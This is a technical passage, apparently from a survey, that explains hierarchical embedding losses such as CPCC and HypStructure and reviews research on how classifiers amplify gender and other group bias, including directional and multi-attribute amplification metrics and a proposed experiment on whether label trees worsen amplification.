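The two terms in the denominator shrink towards the edge, so the same gap in coordinates is a longer distance there. A gap of 0.1 is about 0.2 long if it starts at the centre, but about 2.4 long between 0.89 and 0.99. These distances replace ρ in the CPCC formula.

Finally, HypStructure adds a small penalty for any distance between the root's centroid and the centre of the ball, which leaves room for branches on every side. The full loss is

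loss = classification loss − α × CPCC + β × ‖root‖.

Sinha and colleagues set β to 0.01. They set α to 1 for CIFAR100 and the simpler, ten-class CIFAR10, and to 0.5 for ImageNet100, a sample of 100 ImageNet classes.

### What the tree did to accuracy and distortion

Sinha and colleagues compared HypStructure with a flat model and with the earlier Euclidean method. Besides the CPCC, they measured how far the embeddings were from fitting any tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a total of the two distances within its pairs. In a perfect tree, the two largest totals are equal. The measure is the biggest difference between the two largest totals over all sets of four points, divided by the greatest distance between any two points, so zero means a perfect tree. The table gives averages over three training runs.

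| Dataset | Model | Departure from a tree | CPCC | Accuracy on specific classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Flat | 0.232 | 0.573 | 94.64% |
| CIFAR10 | Euclidean | 0.174 | 0.966 | 94.47% |
| CIFAR10 | HypStructure | 0.094 | 0.992 | 94.79% |
| CIFAR100 | Flat | 0.209 | 0.534 | 74.96% |
| CIFAR100 | Euclidean | 0.213 | 0.779 | 76.07% |
| CIFAR100 | HypStructure | 0.127 | 0.766 | 76.68% |
| ImageNet100 | Flat | 0.168 | 0.429 | 90.01% |
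| ImageNet100 | Euclidean | 0.213 | 0.834 | 89.57% |
| ImageNet100 | HypStructure | 0.134 | 0.841 | 90.12% |

HypStructure clearly made the embeddings more tree-like on all three datasets. Its advantage in matching the given tree was smaller, and on CIFAR100 the Euclidean method matched the tree slightly better. HypStructure's accuracy gain was largest on CIFAR100. On the other two datasets it was less than 0.2 percentage points, too small to matter for most uses.

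They also removed one part of the method at a time on CIFAR100. Accuracy fell from 76.91% with the full version to 76.59% without the centring penalty, 76.22% without the parents and 75.61% without hyperbolic averaging. The averaging step therefore mattered most, and it also determines how much each person in a class counts.

Hyperbolic space affects a representation even without the tree. When Sinha and colleagues used a hyperbolic classification loss with no tree, accuracy on CIFAR100 was 75.81% and the CPCC was 0.664, both higher than for the ordinary flat model. Adding the tree raised them to 76.22% and 0.773. To measure the bias that the hierarchy adds to such a model, an auditor therefore needs to compare it with a hyperbolic model trained without the tree.

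*Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (Flo and Grossmann, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that hyperbolic space is generally better. Flo and Grossmann trained 150 small models to sort 81,446 paintings into 27 styles, with a similar penalty for departing from a tree of art history. The best Euclidean model classified 65.9% of paintings correctly, and the best hyperbolic model 60.6%. The hyperbolic model was better at placing paintings near others from sibling styles, scoring 0.188 against 0.136. It kept that advantage even when the training tree put all the styles at equal distances, which suggests that the advantage came from the space, not the tree.

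They also varied the weight on the tree. A light weight slightly improved both kinds of model. At thirty times that weight, the distances followed the tree much more closely, but accuracy fell to 46.9% for the Euclidean model and 37.4% for the hyperbolic one. A developer who looks only at the CPCC could therefore set the weight far too high.

*Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) extends the idea to larger models. It takes features from the last layer of a model that handles both images and text and maps them into hyperbolic space. Training then pushes each class to lie inside a cone-shaped region that belongs to its parent class.

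### Comparing whole classes instead of centroids

All these versions of the CPCC reduce a class to one point. Zeng, Du and colleagues object that a centroid can misrepresent a class whose members form several clusters. For example, if the embeddings lie along a line, with half of the carers at 0, half at 10 and all of the nurses at 5, both centroids are at 5. The distance between the centroids is then zero, although every carer is 5 away from every nurse.

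Zeng, Du and colleagues replace the centroid distance with the earth mover's distance, which comes from a branch of mathematics called optimal transport. If we picture one class as piles of earth and the other as holes, it is the least total work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount moved times the distance. In symbols, let a_i be the share of the first class's weight on example i, and b_j the share of the second class's weight on example j. The distance is the smallest possible value of

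Σ P_ij × ‖z_i − z_j‖,

where P_ij is the amount moved from i to j, every a_i is used up and every b_j is filled. For the nurses and carers the answer is 5, because everything has to move 5 units.

The new distance is never smaller than the distance between centroids. The two are equal when both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions of the same shape and spread, so the older method is a special case. During training, the centroid version pushes every embedding in a class equally, in the direction that separates the two centroids, while the transport version pushes each embedding according to the examples it is matched with.

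To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers fitted between one and ten Gaussian clusters to the embeddings of each class and chose the best number. The best number averaged 3.1 for CIFAR100, 3.5 for a collection of wildlife photographs and 9.9 for CIFAR10, but only 1.25 for a group of ImageNet subsets, so most of these classes did not form a single round cluster.

Computing the exact earth mover's distance is slow because the time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Zeng, Du and colleagues' shortcut, Fast FlowTree, adds the examples to the label tree as leaves under their classes. Every example in one class is then the same number of steps from every example in another, so the algorithm can match them in any order and then measure the real distances between the matched pairs. This takes time proportional to the number of examples, but the matching ignores which examples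 are actually close.

On CIFAR100 the CPCC on test images was 0.831 with centroids, 0.896 with the exact transport distance and 0.939 with the shortcut. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored each model with the distance it was trained on. Accuracy on the specific classes differed little, at 80.98%, 81.32% and 81.09% respectively. Larger batches help the transport methods, since a class with one or two examples in a batch has hardly any distribution to compare.

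### What the loss leaves free

None of these losses contains a term for demographic groups. The CPCC uses class labels and embeddings, and a model can score a perfect 1 regardless of how it represents men and women within each class. A protected attribute affects the result only through the features correlated with it.

A centroid can also hide a minority. Suppose that 90 of the site's 100 nurses are women with embeddings at 0 on a line, and the other 10 are men with embeddings at 10. The centroid is at 1. It would also be at 1 if all 100 nurses had embeddings at 1, so the CPCC can't distinguish the two arrangements. If the physicians are at 8, the male nurses in the first arrangement are 2 from the physicians and 9 from the centroid of their own occupation, and an employer searching for a nurse is unlikely to find them. The classification loss penalises the model for misclassifying these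 men, but they are only a tenth of the class.

In the transport version, the distance between nurses and physicians rises only slightly, from 7 when all the nurses are together to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 when the men are apart. By default every example has the same weight, so a group that makes up a tenth of a class has a tenth of the influence. Developers can change the weights, but doing so carelessly can spoil the hierarchy. When Zeng, Du and colleagues gave more weight to examples far from their class's centroid, the model almost entirely failed to reproduce the tree on test images.

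Whether a minority forms its own cluster may depend on what the model has to learn. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes a network that sorted coloured digits into odd and even. Its embeddings formed clusters by digit, which the task requires, but not by colour. When the researchers reduced the share of low or high digits in the further training data, accuracy on the reduced group dropped sharply, but reducing the share of red or green digits made little difference. By analogy, male nurses would be at more risk if their profiles differ in ways the model uses to recognise nurses, such as listed specialisms, than if they differ only in ways it does not use.

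An auditor can look for such clusters without knowing anyone's gender or ethnicity. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) uses an algorithm called DOMINO, which clusters examples using features from a separate, ready-made model and the predictions of the model under test. The paper's version doesn't need the correct class labels either, so it can run on new data after a model is in use. The clusters are unnamed, so someone has to read the profiles in each one to find out whether the people in it share a gender, an age or a style of writing.

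## Why a trained model can exceed the bias in its data

A model can link gender or ethnicity to a class more strongly than its training data does, even when the loss has no term for either. This amplification comes only from the model's mistakes. For example, the share of a group that a model classifies as engineers equals the share who are engineers, plus the share it wrongly classifies as engineers, minus the share who are engineers but whom it misses. *BRIDGE the Gap* uses a similar breakdown to show that amplification arises when a model makes more false positives in the favoured group and more false negatives in the other.

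Among the job site's 200 men and 200 women, the amplifying model wrongly added 10 men (5%) and missed 10 women (5%), which accounts for all 10 points of amplification. A model that wrongly added 5 people and missed 5 in each group would make the same number of mistakes without amplifying the bias. To explain amplification, we therefore need to know why a model wrongly adds more people than it misses in one group and does the opposite in another.

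### Groups that are easier to recognise than classes

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups to control the bias exactly. Using standard sets of small images, including CIFAR100 and Fashion MNIST (images of clothing), they randomly labeled half of the classes in each set positive and the other half negative, then trained networks to tell the halves apart. They averaged the results over 20 random splits to limit the influence of any one split.

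The researchers created two groups by inverting some of the pictures. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so they could link it to the classes as strongly as they liked. They inverted positive pictures at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative ones at a rate of 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. They then used Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric to compare this link in the networks' predictions with that in the true labels.

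With no bias in the data (ε = 0), the networks did not amplify bias. They also did not amplify it on Fashion MNIST at ε = 0.5, where the link was already perfect. Between these levels, they consistently amplified the bias, generally by more as the bias in the data grew. On CIFAR100, amplification peaked at a lower level of bias, and at ε = 0.5 the predictions were less biased than the data. Hall and colleagues suggest that the networks could not always detect whether a CIFAR100 picture was inverted. A network they trained to detect inversion was 96% accurate on CIFAR100 and 100% accurate on Fashion MNIST.

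On CIFAR100 with ε = 0.3, amplification was strongest at the beginning of training. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern, such as inverted negatives, but improved much more slowly on the exceptions. Inversion was easy to detect and usually gave the right answer, so relying on it was the fastest way to lower the loss. Amplification fell as the networks learned more about the objects in the pictures, although it rose slightly whenever the learning rate was reduced.

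To test this explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the class and the group. The networks now had to predict whether a picture was inverted, and the object in the picture determined its group. This time the class was easier to recognise than the group, and early in training the networks reduced the bias instead of amplifying it.

In a further test, they blended two CIFAR10 pictures, one that determined the class and one that determined the group:

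blended picture = η × group picture + (1 − η) × class picture.

At η = 0.2 the class picture is clear and the group picture is faint, and at η = 0.8 the reverse. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint. Once the group picture became more visible than the class picture, amplification rose steadily and became positive. Hall and colleagues conclude that amplification occurs mainly when a model can recognise the group more easily than the class.

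A job site probably meets this condition, because a first name or a pronoun often reveals a person's gender, while working out their occupation may require reading the whole profile. The female engineers correspond to the pictures that break the pattern, so a model that has not trained for long enough would tend to misclassify them.

### Model size and the amount of data

Hall and colleagues next varied the depth and width of their CIFAR100 networks, along with weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. Amplification was high in the smallest networks, fell to a minimum, and rose again in larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, while a large one can learn both the class and the group, and uses the group to make its predictions more confident.

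Unlike amplification, accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified bias least. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, and amplification was lowest with 0.00052. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification, and can find the best setting only by testing with data that records people's groups.

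More training data reduced amplification once the training set was large enough. Networks trained on very small sets also amplified less, but probably because they had failed to learn the pattern. Overconfidence, meaning that a model is right less often than its confidence implies, was only weakly related to amplification.

These experiments show what can cause amplification under controlled conditions, but they used only images, with two classes and two groups. Inversion is also a much clearer signal of group membership than the signs of gender or ethnicity in a real profile.

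### Too little evidence, or too much weight on weak evidence

Some amplification is unavoidable when a model is trained only for accuracy. Suppose that 60% of the men on a job site and 10% of the women are engineers, and that the profiles show only gender. The most accurate model labels every man an engineer and no woman, widening the gap from 50 points to 100. If only 40% of the men are engineers, as on our job site, the most accurate model labels nobody an engineer and the gap disappears. When evidence is weak, a model tends to predict the most common answer, so small differences in base rates can become large differences in predictions.

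In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) calculated the size of this effect for classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions. They measure it as how much more often a model predicts a class than the class occurs, regardless of anyone's group. If 75% of examples belong to one class and the averages of the two classes are half a standard deviation apart, their formula implies the best classifier chooses the larger class about 99% of the time. Correcting this excess would make the classifier less accurate. When the two classes are equally common, the best classifier has no such bias.

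But real classifiers can be biased even then. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent, the usual training method, gives too much weight to weak features when there is too little training data. A weak feature is only slightly predictive of the class. If most weak features point towards the same class, their exaggerated weights add up, and the model predicts that class too often.

Suppose a model files a profile under engineering if it scores at least 1.5 points. An engineering qualification should add 2 points, and each of ten minor details, such as a favourite magazine, should add 0.1. A man with all ten details but no qualification should score 1. If the model gives each detail 0.2 points instead, he scores 2 and the model wrongly files him under engineering. If these details are more common in men's profiles, the mistakes will favour men. This last step is an inference, because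 Leino and colleagues did not measure bias between groups.

One experiment used artificial data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature, and 1,000 other features were weak evidence for only one of the classes. The model predicted that class 24.1 percentage points too often. In simulations of this kind, the bias shrank as the training set grew.

Their most successful remedy keeps the features with the most influence for and against a class and discards the rest, as long as accuracy on the training data does not fall. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a deep network predicted the label "attractive" 7.7 points too often. The remedy reduced this to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate dataset it reduced the bias from 47.3 to 10.0 points and raised accuracy from 52.7% to 90.2%, but on a colon dataset it reduced the bias only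 from 23.1 to 22.6 points. The method does not require data on anyone's gender or ethnicity, so a developer who uses it still has to check whether it weakens the link between gender and class.

### One model serving two groups

A shared model can also widen the difference in accuracy between groups when the groups are the same size and neither is linked to a particular class. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, measure this by comparing a shared model with separate models for each group. Let R₁ and R₂ be the average errors on the two groups, f₁ and f₂ the separate models, and f the shared model. Then

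expected difficulty disparity = |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

observed difficulty disparity = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)|

amplification ratio = observed disparity / expected disparity.

A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model has widened the gap. Here are two possible results for the job site.

| Model | Error for men | Error for women | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 10% | 14% | 4 points | |
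| Shared model A | 9% | 17% | 8 points | 2 |
| Shared model B | 15% | 16% | 1 point | 0.25 |

Model A doubles the gap by serving men slightly better and women worse. Model B has a much lower ratio, but it serves both groups worse than separate models would, so an auditor should look at the errors as well as the ratio. This is a different kind of amplification from the one Hall and colleagues measured, because the baseline is a pair of separate models rather than the bias in the data.

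The ratio comes from *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022), which measures it with accuracy instead of error. Bell and Sagun built a two-way task from an easy pair of CIFAR100's parent classes, such as flowers and aquatic mammals, and a hard pair, such as medium-sized mammals and carnivores. They treated each pair as a group and put one of its classes on each side of the task. Across 30 such tasks, the average ratio was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. But LeNet was also inaccurate overall, which leaves less room for a gap between groups. Bell and Sagun attribute the amplification to neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns first, at the expense of the harder group.

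They found a similar effect when they trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces. The training data had equal numbers of faces from each annotated racial group, with the same mix of ages in each. Accuracy was worst for faces annotated as Black. Shared training widened the gap between that group and every other group except faces annotated as White, and it narrowed the gaps between faces annotated as White and all other groups. Adding more faces annotated as Black, until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others, reduced its disadvantage. Showing the network the existing ones twice as often also helped, but less. Equal representation in the training data therefore does not guarantee equal accuracy, and a developer may need to collect extra data for the group for which the model is least accurate.

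Subramonian and colleagues use a simplified linear model of a neural network to explain when to expect a ratio above 1. In their simulations, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, especially when the number of features was close to the number of examples. Smaller models generally reduced it. Unequal noise in the labels could also push the ratio below 1. In one experiment with coloured digits, they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on the green digits did badly, but a model trained on both colours learned enough from the red digits to do about equally well on each.

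Researchers disagree about the effect of training time. In Hall and colleagues' main experiment, amplification was worst early in training, and Bell and Sagun's ratio also peaked early before settling a little above 1. But Subramonian and colleagues' theory predicts that in large models the ratio starts near 1 and rises with longer training. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different measures and models. Still, neither stopping early nor training longer is a reliable remedy, so developers have to measure bias at several points during training.

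### Information lost in an embedding

The causes so far concern how a model learns to predict a class, but an embedding can also lose more information about one group than another. Chuang and Chaintreau (2026), in *Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings*, studied embeddings of social networks, in which each person's coordinates should show whom they are linked to. A common method takes the dot product x of two people's coordinates and predicts a link with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

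When a model gives everyone in a community the same embedding, the score for two members is a sum of squares. That sum cannot be negative, so the predicted probability of a link between them cannot be below 50%. Most real communities are much sparser than that, so the embedding cannot represent their true density, and very different networks can end up with identical embeddings. Adding dimensions does not help, because the problem comes from how the method calculates the score.

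The error is usually larger for smaller and sparser communities. Suppose one community has 70% of the people and another has 30%. Within each community, 10% of the possible links exist, and there are none between the two. Solving Chuang and Chaintreau's equations for this case gives predicted link rates of about 52% in the larger community, 59% in the smaller one and 46% between them. All three are far too high, and the smaller community wrongly appears denser than the larger one.

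The same pattern appeared in a comparison of students in two class years, using 2005 Facebook networks from 100 American universities. The smaller and sparser groups consistently gained too many predicted links, and the differences closely matched the theory. Whether this is harmful depends on the use, because extra links make predictions about a small group less accurate but can also make the group more prominent. The result does not carry over directly to a label tree, because structured training measures distances between classes rather than predicting links between people.

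### Why a hierarchy might make amplification worse

None of these experiments compared a hierarchical model with a flat one, so any claim about how a tree affects amplification is an inference. One argument that a tree makes amplification worse is that sibling classes are harder to tell apart. A nurse's profile resembles a carer's more than a welder's, so a model has less evidence for distinguishing nurses from carers. If Hall and colleagues' finding applies here, the model may rely more on gender for that distinction than for the one between health care and metalwork.

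Structured training could add to the problem by making sibling classes, those that share a parent, more similar. Sinha and colleagues proved that in a representation that follows a balanced tree, the broadest levels account for the strongest patterns. For example, CIFAR100 has 100 classes under 20 parents. Suppose each class has one embedding of length 1, and similarity between two embeddings is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If siblings have a similarity of 0.2 and all other pairs 0, the theorem implies that 20 directions, one for each parent, hold 36% of the total variation. If training raises the similarity between siblings to 0.8, those 20 directions hold 84%, which leaves less variation for telling siblings apart.

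However, this did not make sibling classes harder to distinguish in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. They reported accuracy on both parent and specific classes. Dividing specific-class accuracy by parent-class accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often a model chose the right class once it had the right parent.

| Dataset | Model | Right parent | Right class | Right class, given the right parent |
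|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Flat | 99.16% | 94.64% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR10 | HypStructure | 99.18% | 94.79% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR100 | Flat | 84.15% | 74.96% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR100 | HypStructure | 86.01% | 76.68% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet100 | Flat | 90.77% | 90.01% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet100 | HypStructure | 90.84% | 90.12% | 99.2% |

The last column hardly changes when the tree is added. On CIFAR100, almost all of the improvement came from choosing the right parent more often. Most mistakes on CIFAR10 were between siblings, but on ImageNet100 nearly all involved the wrong parent. Even so, a model can choose between siblings as accurately as before while relying more on gender, and the change would not appear in these averages.

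The older, Euclidean method supports the argument slightly more, since it made new CIFAR100 classes harder to tell apart. Zeng, Du and colleagues found that their transport-based versions generally outperformed it on specific classes and also outperformed the flat model on parent classes.

A wrong parent can also lead to a wrong class. Some systems choose the parent first and then consider only its children. If such a system places a female civil engineer under administration, it can no longer give her the right occupation. Suppose it finds the right parent for 95% of male engineers and 85% of female engineers, and then the right occupation for 90% of those men and 80% of those women. It labels 85.5% of the men correctly but only 68% of the women, so two 10-point gaps become a 17.5-point gap. If the second step were 90% accurate for both groups, the final gap would be 9 points, slightly less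 than the gap at the parent level. The gaps therefore compound only if both steps are unequal. Structured training does not force a model to choose the parent first, but an embedding near the wrong parent is also likely to be nearer the wrong occupations.

### Why a hierarchy might reduce amplification

The main counterargument is that a tree gives the model more information about the classes, for example that nurses and carers have something in common that welders lack. If this makes the class easier to recognise and leaves gender as easy to recognise as before, Hall and colleagues' results suggest that amplification should fall.

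Some indirect evidence suggests that hierarchical training helps models learn more relevant features. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021) tested networks on unfamiliar subclasses of familiar parent classes, such as a new breed of dog. Hierarchically trained networks were up to 3% more accurate than standard models.

*All Mistakes Are Not Equal* (2022) examined misleading cues more directly by comparing maps of the image regions that influenced predictions in a hierarchical model and in flat ones. A flat model recognised a car partly from nearby traffic lights, while the hierarchical model relied less on objects that often appear together. Gender could be a similar cue, since it is often associated with an occupation without being part of it. But the comparison used selected examples and did not involve social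 groups.

A tree that improves a model's accuracy does not necessarily reduce amplification, unless the model becomes perfectly accurate and so amplifies nothing. Hall and colleagues' larger networks were more accurate than the medium-sized ones and amplified more. HypStructure still misclassified 23% of the CIFAR100 pictures, and those mistakes could favour one group.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

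CIFAR100, with some pictures inverted as in Hall and colleagues' work, would be enough for a first test. Each parent category has five classes. Researchers could invert 80% of the pictures in two classes, 20% in another two and 50% in the last. Half of the pictures under every parent would then be inverted, so inversion would help a model choose between sibling classes but not between parents.

The experiment would compare three versions of the same network, each trained several times: a flat model, a model with the real tree, and a model with a tree of the same shape whose classes were shuffled between parents. The shuffled tree would add the same kind of term to the loss but no useful information about the classes. If pulling sibling classes together makes a model rely on group cues, the model with the real tree should amplify bias more than the flat model when choosing between siblings,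 and the difference should grow as inversion becomes easier to see. If the information in the tree protects against amplification, the model with the real tree should amplify bias less than the flat model, and the shuffled tree should not provide the same protection.

Researchers could test the argument about wrong parents by linking inversion to the parents instead and counting how many of the uneven mistakes on specific classes also involve the wrong parent. They could make the same count for a flat model, which predicts only the most specific classes, because each of those classes implies a parent, as *Enforcing Consistency and Fairness in Multi-level Hierarchical Classification* (2025) explains. They would then need to repeat the comparison on real job profiles, where signs of gender are subtler than inversion and some, such as a degree from a women's college, also carry information about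 qualifications.

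## Measuring amplification in a classifier at each level

To test whether a hierarchy adds bias, researchers need to measure each model's amplification at every level of the tree. For two groups and one class, they can compare the gap between the groups in the predictions with the gap in the data. But a tree can have thousands of classes, and the data may link some of them with men and others with women. A metric has to combine the changes in all these gaps without letting changes in opposite directions cancel out.

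### The 2017 metric and its faults

*Men Also Like Shopping* introduced the first metric of this kind. It starts with a bias score, which is one group's share of a class:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures that show activity or object o with a person from group g, and the sum runs over all groups. In imSitu, a collection of pictures of activities, women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions, so the bias score rose by 0.18. The metric averages these changes:

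mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)].

Here b* is computed from the training data, b̃ is computed from the predictions, and |O| is the number of activities or objects. The sum includes a pair only if the group's share in the training data is above 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups, so with two groups the share must be above one half.

Average amplification across 212 activities was 0.050. It was 0.072 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people. For example, men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training data and 100% in the predictions. The metric is easy to apply because it doesn't need correct labels for the test pictures, but it assumes that those pictures resemble the training pictures.

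Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in the metric. It counts only groups with a large share of a class, it does not account for how common each group is overall, and it mixes two kinds of error that need different remedies.

An example with three groups shows why it is a mistake to count only large shares.

| Group | Members outside the class | Members in the class | Members the model puts in the class |
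|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 (all correct) |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Only group 1 has more than a third of the class, with 40 of the 70 members. It also has 40 of the 70 predictions, so the metric is zero even though the model has removed everyone in group 2 from the class and added everyone in group 3. The metric is inconsistent even if we leave out group 3. Wrongly removing the ten members of group 2 raises the metric by 0.2, while wrongly adding the ten remaining people in group 1 raises it by only 0.033.

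The oven pictures in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, show the problem with ignoring base rates. The metric linked ovens with men, but the real link was with women, and the trained model strengthened it. Men's share of the oven pictures was 10 percentage points lower in the predictions than in the data, and the metric recorded this as −0.10, a reduction in bias.

Results for keyboards show how the metric mixes different errors. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model might have predicted keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or predicted men in keyboard pictures that showed women. Wang and Russakovsky checked both. In pictures of men, the model predicted a keyboard 0.20% of the time, less than the true rate of 0.32%. In pictures with a keyboard, it predicted a man 78% of the time, although only 70% showed one.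 The mistake was in predicting gender, so a better object detector would not have fixed it.

### The directional metric

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measures the two kinds of error separately. Attribute-to-task amplification occurs when a person's gender affects the class that the model predicts. To measure it, we keep the true gender fixed and compare predicted with actual classes:

Δ = P(T̂ = 1 | A = 1) − P(T = 1 | A = 1).

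A = 1 means that the person belongs to a particular group, T = 1 means that the person or picture belongs to a particular class, and a hat marks a prediction. Task-to-attribute amplification occurs when the class affects the gender that the model predicts. Here we keep the true class fixed:

Δ = P(Â = 1 | T = 1) − P(A = 1 | T = 1).

Next, we check whether the group and the class are positively linked in the data, meaning that P(A = 1, T = 1) is greater than P(A = 1) × P(T = 1). We keep the sign of Δ if they are and reverse it otherwise. The metric is the average over every pair of group and class, so a positive result means that the links in the data have, on balance, become stronger. In the three-group example, the groups contribute 0, 0.2 and 0.333, and attribute-to-task amplification is 0.178 instead of zero.

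Wang and Russakovsky tested whether the metric could separate the two directions. They trained a network to predict objects and gender from COCO pictures, then covered the people in the pictures and trained it again. The table shows averages over five runs.

| People in the pictures | 2017 metric | Attribute to task | Task to attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.0101 | 0.0009 | 0.0267 |
| Covered with a noisy mask | 0.0141 | −0.0042 | 0.0425 |
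| Covered completely | 0.0193 | −0.0051 | 0.0491 |

When the people in the images were covered, their gender affected the predicted objects less, so attribute-to-task amplification fell. But the network had to predict gender from the objects, so task-to-attribute amplification rose. The 2017 metric showed only an increase.

A system that never predicts gender has no task-to-attribute amplification, and Wang and Russakovsky argue that very few systems have a good reason to predict it. The job site has no such reason, so its auditor mainly needs the attribute-to-task figure. The exception would be a feature that writes profile summaries and has to choose between "he" and "she". Reducing one kind of amplification can increase the other. Equalizer, a captioning model designed to choose gendered words more accurately, corrected the gender in some captions but made new stereotyped mistakes about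 the rest of the picture.

### Why every level needs its own result

Suppose the job site has 100 women and 100 men whose occupations come under "health professional". The model assigns all of them to the right parent category but gets some of their occupations wrong.

| | Nurses in the data | Nurses predicted | Physicians in the data | Physicians predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 75 | 40 | 25 |
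| Men | 20 | 10 | 80 | 90 |

The data link women with nursing and men with medicine, and the model strengthens both links. With their signs adjusted, the four changes are 0.15 and 0.15 for women and 0.10 and 0.10 for men, an average of 0.125. At the parent level, everyone is a health professional in both the data and the predictions, so amplification is zero, and an auditor who reported only the parent classes would miss the amplification within them.

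The parent-level result is zero because a group's rate for a parent is the sum of its rates for the children. The 15 points women gain as nurses cancel the 15 they lose as physicians. Changes in the same direction accumulate. If each of 20 engineering occupations loses half a percentage point of the site's women, the auditor may not notice any single loss, but engineering as a whole loses 10 points.

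Parent-level results also depend on how the tree groups the classes. If nurses and physicians had different parents, the same predictions would give amplification of 0.125 at the parent level. An auditor comparing models trained with different trees should therefore score them all on the same tree.

Averaging over many classes can make serious amplification look trivial. Suppose the site has 1,000 women and 1,000 men in 100 occupations, including the same 200 health professionals, and the model makes no other mistakes. The 15 misclassified women are then 1.5% of all women, and 98 occupations add nothing to the average. The metric falls from 0.125 to 0.00025. An auditor should therefore also calculate the metric separately under each parent, using only the people who belong to that parent, and list the classes with the largest changes.

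For rare classes, a ratio may be more informative than a difference. If 0.4% of men and 0.2% of women work in an occupation, and the model predicts 0.4% and 0.1%, the gap grows by only 0.1 percentage points, but women's rate falls from half of men's to a quarter. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used a ratio on the COMPAS data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a simple model trained on it. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, but they tested the existing risk scores, not a newly trained model. When a class is small, one or two people can change the ratio greatly.

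Studies also use different scales. In the nursing example, the gap grows from 40 to 65 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* subtracts the first gap from the second, which gives 0.25, twice the directional figure.

*Enforcing Consistency and Fairness in Multi-level Hierarchical Classification* contains the closest published comparison of flat and hierarchical classifiers at several levels. The researchers trained both kinds of classifier on text features from seven language models. They used Amazon product reviews, with 6, 64 and 510 classes at the three levels, and DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia articles with 9, 70 and 219 classes. They sorted the texts into male, female and neutral by searching for gendered keywords, then measured departures from equalized odds at each level.

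Averaged over the three levels, the hierarchical classifier was less fair than the flat one for five of the seven language models on Amazon reviews, but for only one on DBpedia. No difference exceeded 0.017, and the paper gives a single figure for each model, so chance could explain some of the differences. The study measured unequal errors, not amplification. The researchers extracted the features before training the classifiers, so the hierarchy could not change the representation.

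### Combinations of labels

The 2017 and directional metrics measure amplification for one label at a time. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, showed that this can hide a link between gender and a combination of labels. In imSitu, most pictures of people unloading things show men, and so do most indoor pictures. But most pictures of people unloading things indoors show women, often with laundry or dishes.

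They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits divided into two arbitrary groups. They turned some corners of the pictures white so that each corner was white equally often in both groups, but some combinations of white corners were more common in one group. For instance, 80% of the training pictures with both left corners white belonged to one group, and this share rose to 92% in the predictions. The older metrics gave zero, and the multi-attribute version of the 2017 metric gave 0.092.

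The new metric includes every combination of labels that occurs in both the training and the test data. It also averages the absolute values of the changes, so increases and decreases can't cancel out. In another test, the 2017 metric was close to zero even though one label had a change of 0.61 and another −0.60. But without the sign, a model that reduces bias can score the same as one that amplifies it, so an auditor still needs the signed results.

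On the job site, combining an occupation with its parent adds no information, because the occupation already implies the parent. Combinations matter more for skills, since one person can have many skills. But ESCO's 13,939 skills form about 97 million possible pairs, and most of them will occur rarely or never.

Rare combinations can distort the average because the metric gives them the same weight as common ones, as Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) point out in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*. When they left out the rare combinations in COCO, the score of a model they had trained to reduce bias fell from 7.88 to 0.73, so those combinations accounted for most of the apparent amplification.

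### Balanced data

The directional metric has a different weakness when every class contains equal numbers of men and women. Suppose half of the people cooking in a set of pictures are women, and most of the women wear hairnets while most of the men do not. If the hairnets are unlabelled, the data look unbiased, but a model can still learn to predict gender from hairnets. Because cooking and gender are not correlated in the data, an increase for one gender cancels the decrease for the other, and the metric comes out as zero.

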